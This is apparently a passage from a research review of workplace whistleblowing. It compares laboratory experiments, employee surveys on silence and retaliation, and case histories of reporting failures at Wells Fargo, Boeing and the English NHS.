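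In a statement from the American Accounting Association, Wainberg and Perreault recommend that employers still say plainly that they forbid retaliation, and that they publicise cases in which an employee reported misconduct and suffered no harm. Hellegaard reports that they also suggest describing the employer's commitment to ethical conduct instead of listing protections. This advice is easy to follow, but the experiment measured willingness to report, not actual reporting. The wording of a policy may hardly affect staff who have watched a colleague lose a job for speaking up, because they already have a vivid picture of retaliation.

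### Rewards, public approval and loyalty

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested rewards together with public opinion. They recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and divided most of them into firms with one manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving difficult sums or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six other participants who represented the public. The employees shared in the gain. Each of the 206 employees had to state whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

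Butler and colleagues varied whether a whistleblower received a $5 reward, whether the public knew that the misconduct cost them money, and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of harm, faces | 9% | 40% |
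| Public aware of harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of harm, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised willingness by 30 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations and had no effect in the fourth. Butler and colleagues had not expected this exception, and speculate that refusing the money may have let employees prove to themselves that they were loyal. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so it would make sense to repeat the experiment before trying to explain the exception.

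On average, the prospect of public judgment reduced employees' willingness to report by 16 percentage points when the public did not know of the harm and raised it by 16 points when it did. Employees seem to have expected thanks from people who knew they were victims and disapproval from everyone else. But the increase came entirely from employees who were also offered money. Without a reward, willingness fell slightly, from 23% to 18%, even when the public knew of the harm.

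If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, publicity would deter reports about harm that its victims can't see. In the US, the SEC protects the identity of its whistleblowers, but people who sue under the False Claims Act eventually become known because they have to bring a court case.

Critics of rewards worry that payment will displace the wish to do the right thing. Butler and colleagues found no sign that rewards weakened the effect of public approval. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, however, reports an experiment in which reward programmes sometimes led to less reporting than offering no reward. In the reporting rule, m includes both a clear conscience and cash. If a reward worth 5 to the clerk removed the 10 she gets from a clear conscience, m would fall by half. A large enough reward would outweigh the loss, so this objection applies mainly to small rewards.

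Employers might avoid the problem by giving the money to someone else. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied "prosocial" rewards for internal reports, which benefit others and leave the whistleblower with less money than a cash reward would. These rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. The researchers found weak evidence that the rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral.

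Loyalty can keep people from reporting misconduct even when they have no reason to fear retaliation. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, report five studies linking decisions about whistleblowing to how much people value fairness relative to loyalty. They found this link both when they compared people with different values and when they experimentally changed the relative weight people gave to each. Their newspaper article on the studies, *The Whistle-Blower's Quandary* (2013), describes potential whistleblowers as unsure whether reporting is heroism or betrayal.

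The Santa Barbara experiment offers a small piece of supporting evidence. Before the reporting game, members of each firm did puzzles and sums together, and everyone earned money for each problem that any of them solved. Employees who owed more of these earnings to their teammates were less willing to report the manager. An employee whose team had scored twice as much as he had was about 15 points less likely to report than one whose team had scored the same as he had. These groups had existed for less than 90 minutes, and years of working together would presumably create a stronger sense of debt.

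Loyalty can also lead people to report. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between two loyalties, and that the choice depends on how abstractly they think about the situation. An engineer may keep quiet about a defect when thinking about close colleagues, but report it when thinking about the profession or the public. The researchers suggest that employers remind staff of the larger groups they belong to. This advice is riskier in an organisation with a cause, because staff who identify the larger group with the cause may feel that loyalty to it requires silence, which allows mission-justified misconduct to continue.

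### Laboratory and field results compared

Laboratory and field results agree most closely that deniability increases reporting. Chassang and Zehnder found preliminary laboratory evidence that hard garbling has a lasting effect on reporting, whereas randomised response stops working as participants learn to ignore its instructions. In a factory experiment in Bangladesh, garbling also raised reporting among workers who had real supervisors and averaged less than seven years of schooling. That experiment covered one company, whose senior managers had asked for help. Each worker answered the harassment questions under garbling only once, so only the laboratory evidence addresses whether the effect would last through years of repeated surveys.

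Rewards increased reporting both in the laboratory and under the False Claims Act, but by different amounts. A $5 reward roughly tripled willingness to report in two of the four situations tested at Santa Barbara and more than quadrupled it in a third, while court rulings that increased payouts under the Act raised the number of lawsuits by 6.9%. The rulings enlarged a reward that already existed, so a smaller effect was likely. Students who reported were also certain to end up $2.50 ahead, whereas a real whistleblower has less than a one in five chance of a settlement, waits years for the money and may lose a career. Laboratory percentages are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many more reports a new law would bring.

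Most of the students' decisions were also hypothetical in practice. They stated in advance what they would do if their manager broke the law, but only about 8% of the 103 managers did, and an employee's decision to report took effect in three firms. Butler and colleagues cite a review of dozens of experiments, which found that any effect measured with such advance commitments also appeared when people reacted to real events. This makes the direction of the effects more credible, but the review compared two laboratory methods, not a laboratory with a workplace. Because so few managers broke the law, the experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence. Fewer managers did so when whistleblowers could earn a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

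The studies disagree most about false reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues' participants lied when protection gave them an incentive to, whereas Dey and colleagues found no large increase in baseless lawsuits when payouts rose. Boudreau and colleagues checked their factory data for signs of lying. Garbling had raised reports of threats by 12 points among men and only 3 among women. Because men are much more likely to become supervisors, some might have used the cover to file false reports against rivals. If so, the effect should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, which the factories informally require for promotion, but there was no consistent difference.

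The two results are compatible because the workers had nothing to gain from lying. Management received only totals, and no supervisor faced punishment because of an answer. The laboratory employees, by contrast, could save their jobs by lying. Boudreau and colleagues say the next step is to keep the same cover for workers and gradually attach consequences to the reports. They suggest starting with mild ones, such as sending a supervisor on a training course, because a worker who wants a rival's job has little reason to lie just to get the rival sent on a course.

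## Surveys of silence and retaliation

Hotline logs don't include employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Researchers can find them by asking staff whether they have seen wrongdoing, whether they told anyone and what happened next. In the main surveys, between a quarter and a half of witnesses stayed silent. Estimates of retaliation vary much more, from about 1% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers asked different groups different questions.

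### Four surveys

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees and studies the civil service. Its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares random samples from 1992 and 2010. The 1992 survey had 13,432 respondents, a 64% response rate, and the 2010 survey had about 42,000, a 58% response rate.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that promotes corporate ethics programmes, has surveyed employees since 1994. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 US employees of for-profit companies, surveyed in 2023. The international edition, *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), covers 75,495 people in 42 countries, who answered through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023.

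Whistling While They Work 2 is the largest study in Australia and New Zealand. Its main survey reached 17,778 people at 46 public, private and non-profit organisations in 2017 and 2018 (Brown 2019, *Clean as a whistle*).

| | US federal staff, 2010 | US companies, 2023 | 42 countries, 2022–23 (medians) | Australia and New Zealand, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who observed wrongdoing | 11% | 46% | 65% | 41% |
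| Witnesses who reported it | 65% | 64% | 72% | about 70% |
| Reporters who said they suffered for it | 36% of those known to be the source | 49% | 46% | 42% |

### What counts as observed, reported and retaliation

The 11% and 46% in the first row don't show that misconduct is rarer in federal agencies than in companies, because the surveys asked different questions. MSPB asked a single question about whether the person had seen or obtained direct evidence of "illegal or wasteful activities" involving their agency in the past 12 months. ECI asked about a list of specific violations, 26 in the international edition, and counted anyone who had seen at least one. A list reminds people of incidents they wouldn't recall from a general question, and ECI's includes minor violations such as breaches of internet policy. The Australian figure has no one-year limit and includes what people saw at previous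 employers.

The type of wrongdoing also differs. When MSPB asked federal employees who had seen wrongdoing which was the most serious, 39% named waste from a badly managed programme and 0.2% named bribery. In the Australian survey, 34% of reports concerned only workplace matters, such as bullying or unfair promotion.

MSPB also used "reported" loosely. Federal witnesses could choose several answers when asked whom they had told. About 33% had told their immediate supervisor, 36% a co-worker and 21% a relative or friend, while only 5% had gone to their agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct. MSPB counted as silent only the 35% who said they had not reported the activity, so some of those it counted as reporting may have told only a co-worker, relative or friend. Near and Miceli's definition requires a report to someone who may be able to act, so by that standard the reporting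 rate is probably below 65%.

Retaliation figures depend heavily on who is in the denominator. The 2010 federal results imply roughly the following for every 1,000 employees:

- 111 saw wrongdoing.
- 72 of them reported it.
- 31 of those became known as the source.
- 11 of those experienced or were threatened with reprisal.

The retaliation rate is therefore 36% of reporters who were identified, 15% of all reporters, or 1% of all staff. The 15% figure assumes that nobody retaliated against unidentified reporters. At ECI's rates, 1,000 company employees would include 460 witnesses, 294 reporters and 144 people who experienced retaliation, or 14% of all staff.

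Another MSPB measure includes people who saw retaliation happen to somebody else. MSPB's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1% of all federal employees had observed or experienced retaliation for whistleblowing in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021. The 2010 figure comes from the same survey as the 1%, but it can count one case many times because a case can have many witnesses. The 2021 question was fairly narrow. MSPB's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* (2021) asked whether, in the past two years, an official in the respondent's own work unit had taken or threatened a personnel action because of a disclosure, which would exclude shunning by colleagues.

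In the Australian survey, the rate depends on the wording of the question. Of the people who had reported wrongdoing, 42% said management and colleagues had treated them badly, but 82% named at least one negative repercussion from a list that included stress and a drop in their own work performance. About 49% named a formal repercussion, such as dismissal, a poor appraisal or the loss of a promotion. Stress can come from the wrongdoing itself or from waiting for an investigation, so the 82% measures how unpleasant reporting is rather than how often employers punish it.

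### How far to trust the answers

Employees may be wrong about why they were treated badly after reporting, for example why they received a poor appraisal. MSPB lists this as one possible explanation for its results, along with managers who fail to explain their decisions.

The Australian researchers also asked managers and compliance staff about cases they had handled or knew of, which provides a partial check on the reporters' answers. These respondents said the reporter had been treated badly in 34% of cases, compared with 42% among reporters themselves. The two groups described different cases, so this doesn't test individual claims, but the reporters' answers are hard to dismiss as mere grievance when people on the organisation's side give a similar figure. By contrast, companies in NAVEX's records upheld only 16% of formal retaliation complaints. Managers seem more willing to acknowledge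 mistreatment in a survey than in a finding against a named colleague, although bad treatment is also a much lower standard than proven retaliation.

Other errors run in the opposite direction. MSPB surveyed current federal employees, so it missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting and not returned to federal work. Even so, 9% of those describing reprisals in 2010 said they had been fired. This puzzled MSPB, because they could be in the sample only if they had got the job back or found another federal one. The Australian survey avoided part of this problem by letting people describe a previous employer, and a quarter of those who had reported wrongdoing did so. But its organisations had volunteered, and Brown thinks that most already had a strong interest in whistleblowing. He also notes that in most studies only about half of witnesses report.

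ECI's figures change between publications. The 2024 edition gives the US retaliation rate for 2020 as 66%, but the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a bulletin that summarises ECI's original publication, gives 79%. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gives the share of US witnesses who reported what they saw as 69%, but the 2024 edition gives 75% for 2017. ECI may have changed its sample or its method of calculation. Either way, a ten-point change between editions isn't good evidence that workplaces have changed.

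MSPB's comparison of 1992 and 2010 is more solid. The share of identified reporters who described reprisals or threats barely moved, from 37% to 36%, which suggests that managers who knew whom to blame behaved much the same in both years. But the share of reporters who became known as the source fell from 53% to 43%. On the same assumption as before, the retaliation rate among all reporters fell from about 20% to 15%, almost entirely because more of them stayed unidentified. This continued an older trend. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that, in 14 agencies surveyed twice, the share of reporters who stayed unidentified rose from 24% in 1980 to 41% in 1983.

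### Fear and futility

Witnesses may keep quiet because they fear reprisal (a high q × C in the reporting rule) or because they expect nothing to change (a low p). These reasons need different remedies, since a law against retaliation does nothing to encourage someone who thinks management will ignore the report.

Federal surveys have repeatedly found that the more common reason for not reporting misconduct is the belief that reporting is futile. In 1983, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The main reason, given by 53%, was the belief that nothing would be done to correct the problem. That matches the 1981 federal survey that Near and Miceli cite.

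In 2010 MSPB asked all its respondents, not just witnesses, what would affect their decision whether to report if they saw wrongdoing the next day. The most common concern was whether they had enough proof, which 74% said would matter to at least some extent. About 58% would wonder whether the problem was serious enough. The belief that nothing would be done came next, at 54%, ahead of concern about suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%) and other forms of retaliation (39%).

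This ranking slightly understates fear, because MSPB divided the personal consequences among about ten items, including lost promotions, poor appraisals and strained relations with co-workers. Someone who feared only one of these would raise only one of the percentages, so the share who feared at least one could well exceed 54%. But a shorter list in the same survey had a single item for protection from "any sort of reprisal", which 62% called important, compared with 90% who said the same about something being done. Futility therefore still ranks above fear when fear is a single item, though 80% also wanted their identity kept confidential, and people usually want that because they are afraid.

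Data from companies suggest the opposite. Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), from a firm that sells ethics assessments, draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses at 98 companies. Half of the employees who had seen misconduct said they did not report it. In a comment on the report, the employment law firm Outten & Golden says that 59% of those who would not report cited fear of retaliation. The firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in a high figure. ECI's *Many Employees Are Not Confident That Whistleblowers Are Safe From Retaliation* gives a much lower figure, a global median of 15% of silent witnesses, but it covers only those who said that fear of retaliation by co-workers had deterred them.

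One reason for the difference may be job security. US federal employees have traditionally been hard to dismiss, while most American companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason. People who feel safe in their jobs can think less about retaliation and more about whether a report will work. If so, the federal results apply less well to private employees whose pay and shares depend on staying at the company.

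Fear of retaliation may have grown even in government. The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service surveyed federal staff in November and December 2025, after the government cancelled its own annual survey. Only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. But the survey was open to everyone, so its 11,083 respondents were self-selected, and about 500,000 people usually answer the official one, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. The Partnership warns against comparing its results with earlier years.

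Some frightened witnesses may also say that they kept silent because a report would have been pointless, since that is more dignified than admitting fear. Employees who doubt that management will act also have more reason to fear retaliation, because a report that leads nowhere leaves the wrongdoer in place and able to retaliate.

Some of the pessimism seems justified. In the Australian survey, 34% of ordinary employees who reported wrongdoing said that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated or dealt with it. Among managers and compliance staff, the figure was 16% for cases they knew of. Part of this gap could exist because nobody told the employees what had happened to their reports, which is easy to fix. That can't explain the 16%, which comes from the people closest to the investigations.

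### Loyalty and the police code of silence

Lists of reasons for staying silent tend to miss loyalty, because witnesses who feel bound to protect a colleague may not think of their silence as a decision. The best-known evidence comes from the police. For *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority*, Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues (2000) conducted telephone interviews with 925 randomly chosen officers from 121 US departments.

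Of the officers surveyed, 52% agreed that it was not unusual for police to turn a blind eye to improper conduct by other officers, and 61% disagreed that officers always report serious criminal abuses of authority. Yet only 17% thought that a code of silence was an essential part of the trust needed for good policing. Most officers apparently disapproved of the code but believed that their colleagues followed it.

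Officers' expectations help explain how the code survives. About two-thirds (67%) said that an officer who reported a colleague would probably get the cold shoulder from others, and a quarter agreed that whistleblowing was not worth it. An officer who depends on colleagues for help in danger has good reason to fear being shunned, so C can be high even if nobody in management retaliates. If officers also overestimate how many of their colleagues support the code, it could persist even if few of them privately want it.

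Weisburd and colleagues asked mainly about officers in general, a common way to get franker answers on a sensitive subject. The 52% therefore measures what officers believe about the police, and those beliefs may come from a few notorious cases or from rumour. It can't be converted into a rate of silence comparable with MSPB's 35%.

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions*, studied people who had encountered wrongdoing at work. Those who valued fairness more than loyalty were more likely to have reported it, even after allowing for organisational and situational factors. This extends the earlier experiments on fairness and loyalty to real decisions, but people described their values after the event, and having reported a colleague may lead someone to see themselves as putting fairness first.

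### Who reports and who suffers for it

Much research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do, which is a poor guide to what they actually do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting. An employee with strong moral views will readily say that they would report a fraud, but when the fraud is real and the culprit is a friend or a boss, many other considerations affect the decision.

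That gap weakens several of the findings above. MSPB's 2010 list of concerns and the 59% in Ethisphere's data both concern hypothetical reports. The 1983 federal result is better evidence that people stay silent because they think reporting is futile, since it covers people who knew of actual misconduct.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the circumstances of a case predict retaliation better than the reporter's characteristics do. The Australian survey supports this. The wrongdoer's seniority was the strongest predictor of bad treatment by management, followed by how confidential the report had stayed. Reports that mixed a personal grievance with a public interest concern also led to worse treatment. A history of disputes with management made no significant difference, which counts against the common suspicion that whistleblowers who complain of mistreatment are simply difficult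 employees. Together, these factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in how management treated whistleblowers.

In the same survey, reporters whose organisation assessed the risk of retaliation as soon as they came forward rated their treatment by management at 3.8 out of 5. The rating was 2.5 among those whose organisation made no assessment, and only slightly higher, at 2.8, where the assessment came after trouble had begun. Well-run organisations are more likely both to assess the risk early and to treat people decently, so the assessment may explain only part of the difference. All 36 organisations that answered a question about these assessments said they made them, but only 8% of reporters knew of one in their own case.

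*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli, Near and Van Scotter, 2008) surveyed staff at a large US military base. Whistleblowers who lacked support from others at work reported more retaliation, and women reported more than men. As in the Australian study, each person answered only once, so the lack of support may be a result of the retaliation rather than a cause. Colleagues might withdraw their support because management has begun to punish someone.

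### Does retaliation silence other people?

The surveys provide little direct evidence that punishing one whistleblower silences others, though most writing on whistleblowing assumes it does. A good test would follow people who had seen a colleague punished for reporting and count how many reported wrongdoing they later witnessed. None of the large surveys did this.

ECI's figures seem to contradict the idea that retaliation silences people. If it did, one would expect reporting to be lowest where retaliation is most common. But between 2020 and 2023, the US retaliation rate fell from 66% to 49%, and the share of witnesses who reported misconduct also fell, from 71% to 64%. In 2023, employees who worked mainly on the road had both the highest retaliation rate (74%) and the highest reporting rate (78%), compared with 42% and 59% for remote staff.

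ECI's explanation is that more reporting leads to more retaliation. It has also found that people who report to several places are more likely to face retaliation, perhaps because the first recipient did nothing. Serious misconduct could also raise the rates of both reporting and retaliation, by giving witnesses a stronger reason to report and wrongdoers a stronger reason to retaliate.

A chilling effect can also produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a company has 100 witnesses, 40 of whom work for managers who always retaliate and 60 for managers who never do. In the first year, 30 of the 40 and 40 of the 60 report, so 30 of the 70 reporters (43%) face retaliation. Word spreads, and the next year only 10 of the 40 report, while 40 of the 60 still do. The retaliation rate falls to 10 in 50 (20%), although no manager has improved and 20 more incidents stay hidden. A low retaliation rate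 is therefore reassuring only if staff still report the managers who are most likely to retaliate.

Retaliation may have silenced some board members. In the *Global Integrity Report* by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, about 40% of board members had suffered retaliation for reporting or seen someone else suffer it, compared with 16% of employees. Over two years, 43% of board members and 19% of employees had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves. This is consistent with retaliation discouraging people from reporting, but people at the top also hear of more misconduct and more retaliation, so they have more chances to stay silent about it.

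MSPB has clearer evidence that retaliation and other banned personnel practices affect onlookers in some way. In 2021, 64% of federal staff who had neither seen nor experienced such a practice were engaged in their work, according to a 16-question measure. The figure was 33% among those who had only seen it happen to others and 16% among those personally affected. Disengaged employees seem unlikely to take risks for their employer, but MSPB did not link these answers to whether respondents later reported wrongdoing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's natural experiment with unemployment benefits remains the best evidence that fear keeps witnesses quiet.

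### From retaliation to outside channels

Brown argues that repercussions for people who report wrongdoing, "far from silencing them, may become the trigger for public exposure", especially when the organisation has also failed to deal with the original problem. The reporting rule may explain why. Before the purchasing clerk reports, the risk of losing her job is a strong reason to stay quiet. Once she has lost it, her employer has much less to threaten her with, and her anger at how it treated her may give her a new motive to speak out.

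Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019) reports that fewer than 1% of Australian whistleblowers go to the media, and then only after trying internal or regulatory channels. In the 2010 federal survey, 0.6% of witnesses had told the news media.

Rehg and colleagues found that retaliation was associated with reporting to outside channels. A single survey leaves the order of events uncertain, because employers may also retaliate against people for reporting outside. MSPB's data are clearer because they include what people did about the reprisal. Only 1% of federal witnesses had reported the original wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases. Among those who then experienced or were threatened with reprisal, 9% filed a complaint there, up from 2% in 1992. Those complaints concerned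 the reprisal and not necessarily the original wrongdoing, but an investigator looking into the reprisal will often learn of the wrongdoing too.

About a quarter of the federal employees who described reprisals in 2010 took no action over them. A dishonest manager who retaliates is betting that the victim will also do nothing rather than go to an investigator. In either case, the victim will probably stop using the internal channel, so a drop in internal reports is more worrying when complaints to regulators are rising.

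## Case histories of channels that failed

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker traced the cases of 30 whistleblowers from their first report to their last. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

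Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 clearly suffered retaliation and the evidence was uncertain for another three, so the share is between 57% and 67%. At least 20% lost their jobs unfairly and at least 13% received death threats. Thirteen of the 30 had worried about retaliation before they reported, and five had not. Beri and Baker could not tell in the other 12 cases, so the true share who worried is between 43% and 83%.

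Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to someone outside. A person whose employer fixed the problem after one internal report would be unlikely to appear among these whistleblowers, so the figures don't show that internal channels usually fail.

The retaliation rate has a similar bias. It is higher than the 36–49% in the large surveys, probably in part because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 150 of them face retaliation. If a case has a 10% chance of becoming well known when there is retaliation and a 1% chance when there isn't, the public will hear of 15 cases with retaliation and eight or nine without. About 64% of the well-known cases would involve retaliation, although the true rate is 15%. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled famous and successful whistleblowers, and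 think this partly explains why only 13% had sought anonymity.

Case histories are better evidence of how channels fail than of how often they fail. Official investigators can obtain emails, board papers and complaint files, so they can trace where a report went and who had a chance to act on it. But they investigated the four organisations below because something had already gone wrong. Many other organisations may have the same weaknesses without ever having a scandal.

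### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell several products to every customer. A 2006 initiative called "Going for Gr-Eight" aimed to double the number per customer to eight. Some employees who couldn't meet their targets opened accounts customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank paid a $185 million fine for practices that had created as many as 2 million phony accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*.

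Wells Fargo staff had been reporting problems with sales practices for more than a decade. The fullest account is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors, whose law firm, Shearman & Sterling, conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. In August 2004 the bank's own investigators wrote that employees felt they could not reach their targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets. The chief auditor and several personnel managers received this advice, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

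The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also had warnings. According to its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examiners met with Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail division, in January 2010 and asked her about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the incentive plans. Tolstedt replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The review found no evidence that the examiners looked further into the cause.

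Her answer was plausible. A high number of reports often does reflect trust, and Stubben and Welch later found that companies with busier hotlines tend to have fewer lawsuits. A general willingness to speak up should increase reports on many subjects, but the largest category of cases on the bank's ethics hotline was the gaming of sales incentives. The examiners could have asked why so many people were complaining about that.

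The directors' consultants also measured the problem by the share of new accounts that received a deposit. Customers who want a bank account usually put money in it, so a fall in this share suggests that staff are opening unwanted accounts. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose to more than 95% by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct followed the opposite path, rising from 2007 to a peak in late 2013 and then falling, so the number of reports moved roughly in line with misconduct. A trend in one kind of complaint at one company may therefore be informative, even though a comparison of total reports between companies is not. The evidence is imperfect because the bank paused some of its monitoring for violations around the time of the peak, which could have reduced the number of cases found.

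Wells Fargo did act on individual reports. Sales violations led to the dismissal or resignation of 935 employees in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012. The bank's auditors rated its system for detecting violations "Effective", partly because it found offenders and the bank dismissed them. In July 2012 the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They did not follow it up, and one said he had assumed the head of security was doing so.

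Accounts of what the board knew differ in emphasis. The OCC points out that from 2005 the board received regular reports showing sales violations as the largest category of hotline cases. The independent directors reply that this information went to the audit committee in quarterly documents of 50 to 150 pages, which did not mark it as a noteworthy risk. Both accounts can be true, though the directors were judging their own board. The issue got serious attention only after the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about it in late 2013. The directors say they did not learn until the bank's 2016 settlement with the authorities that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs.

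Some people who reported the misconduct lost their jobs too. A Wells Fargo manager in Los Angeles told his superiors and the ethics hotline that he suspected two subordinates of fraud, and the bank forced him out in 2010. About seven years later, OSHA ordered the bank to rehire him and pay $5.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017). The bank planned to contest the order. The National Law Review describes a second order three months later, for a woman the bank had fired in September 2011 after she objected to colleagues opening accounts without customers' knowledge.

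Shearman & Sterling nevertheless found no pattern of retaliation in a limited review, which it had not finished when the directors published their findings. As part of that review, the bank's outside employment lawyers checked the files of 885 employees who had either given their names to the hotline and faced disciplinary action within a year, or alleged retaliation in the media. The lawyers flagged eight files as raising concerns. That small number is weak evidence that retaliation was rare, because a manager who dismisses someone for reporting will seldom write that down. Shearman & Sterling also asked 11 former employees for interviews, and only three agreed. The hotline calls in the review went back only to 2011, after the Los Angeles manager's dismissal.

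Reporting to the regulator was also unreliable. From 2012 to 2016, the OCC's bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices but had no documents for eight of them. The Treasury's inspector general later concluded that an adequate process could have detected the rise in complaints and helped the OCC act sooner, as American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’* reports.

### Boeing

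After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, Congress ordered a review of safety management at aircraft manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, appointed a panel of experts, who read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. The panel completed its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024 and made 27 findings.

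Boeing set up a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity. They were also unsure which of the company's several systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not consistently enter these concerns in the safety system, so the panel could not verify that anyone had resolved them. Employees who filed a report did not always hear what came of it.

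The panel also learned that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might have to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the organisation. Some employees said this prospect made them hesitate to report. Under this arrangement, the purchasing clerk's complaint about her manager's invoices could go to the manager himself or to his boss.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees carry out inspections and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them under separate management to protect their independence, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. However, managers could still punish them through their salaries or furlough ranking. Some employees said their superiors had begun to treat them differently or had made changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested.

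The panel's evidence concerns what employees believed and how the procedures worked. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, so its findings don't establish that Boeing could have prevented either crash by acting on a report. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

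Boeing then changed Speak Up so that a report no longer goes to the direct manager of the person who filed it, according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). People who file reports can also follow their progress on a private page. As Boeing describes it, the new rule does not cover managers higher in the same chain, who were also part of the panel's concern.

Reports at Boeing rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024 and had nearly quadrupled from the 2023 level by 2025. Boeing attributes the increase to growing trust. Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* points out that the company did not disclose the number of reports for 2024. Most of the growth came in the first year. For every 100 reports in 2023, there were 320 in 2024 and slightly under 400 in 2025.

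In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off a Boeing 737 in flight. Submissions to the company's reporting channel in the first two months of that year were more than 500% higher than a year earlier, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). The accident may have made employees look harder for defects, and Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 of them in 2024 to recognise and report hazards. Either could have raised the count even if trust in the channel stayed the same.

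A survey of the Boeing employees who work on the FAA's behalf is better evidence of improvement. The share who felt that someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. An outside company ran the survey under FAA oversight, and 67% of the roughly 900 employees who received it in 2024 responded. But more than 50 of them said they had experienced interference, and those who feared their managers most may not have answered.

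Boeing's separate ethics office publishes more useful figures. Boeing (2026) reports 4,624 requests for investigation in the year to October 2025, about 2.5 per 100 employees, and a substantiation rate of 42%. More than a quarter of the requests lacked enough information to investigate.

### The National Health Service in England

Sir Robert Francis led the public inquiry into the neglect of patients at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands. High death rates and a campaign by relatives had drawn attention to the neglect. In a later review, in 2015, he found that the culture of the National Health Service (NHS) did not always support staff who spoke up, and that patients and workers suffered as a result. That review led to the National Guardian's Office and its network of Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who work within NHS organisations and give staff a confidential way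 to raise concerns outside their line of management.

There are now more than 1,500 guardians. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) shows that their cases rose more than fivefold, from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25. Growth then stopped, with 18,113 cases in the first half of 2025/26 compared with 18,163 a year earlier. About 42% of the latest cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and 17% involved patient safety or the quality of care. Only 12% were anonymous, compared with more than half at the median organisation in NAVEX's records, perhaps because staff can talk to a guardian in confidence without hiding their names.

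The number of cases brought to NHS guardians nearly doubled between 2021/22 and 2024/25, but the score for speaking up in the 2025 NHS staff survey fell to a five-year low of 6.37 out of 10. The rise in cases therefore does not seem to reflect growing trust. Part of it may reflect the larger number of guardians. Staff may also turn to a guardian because they have lost faith in their managers, in which case more cases would indicate less trust.

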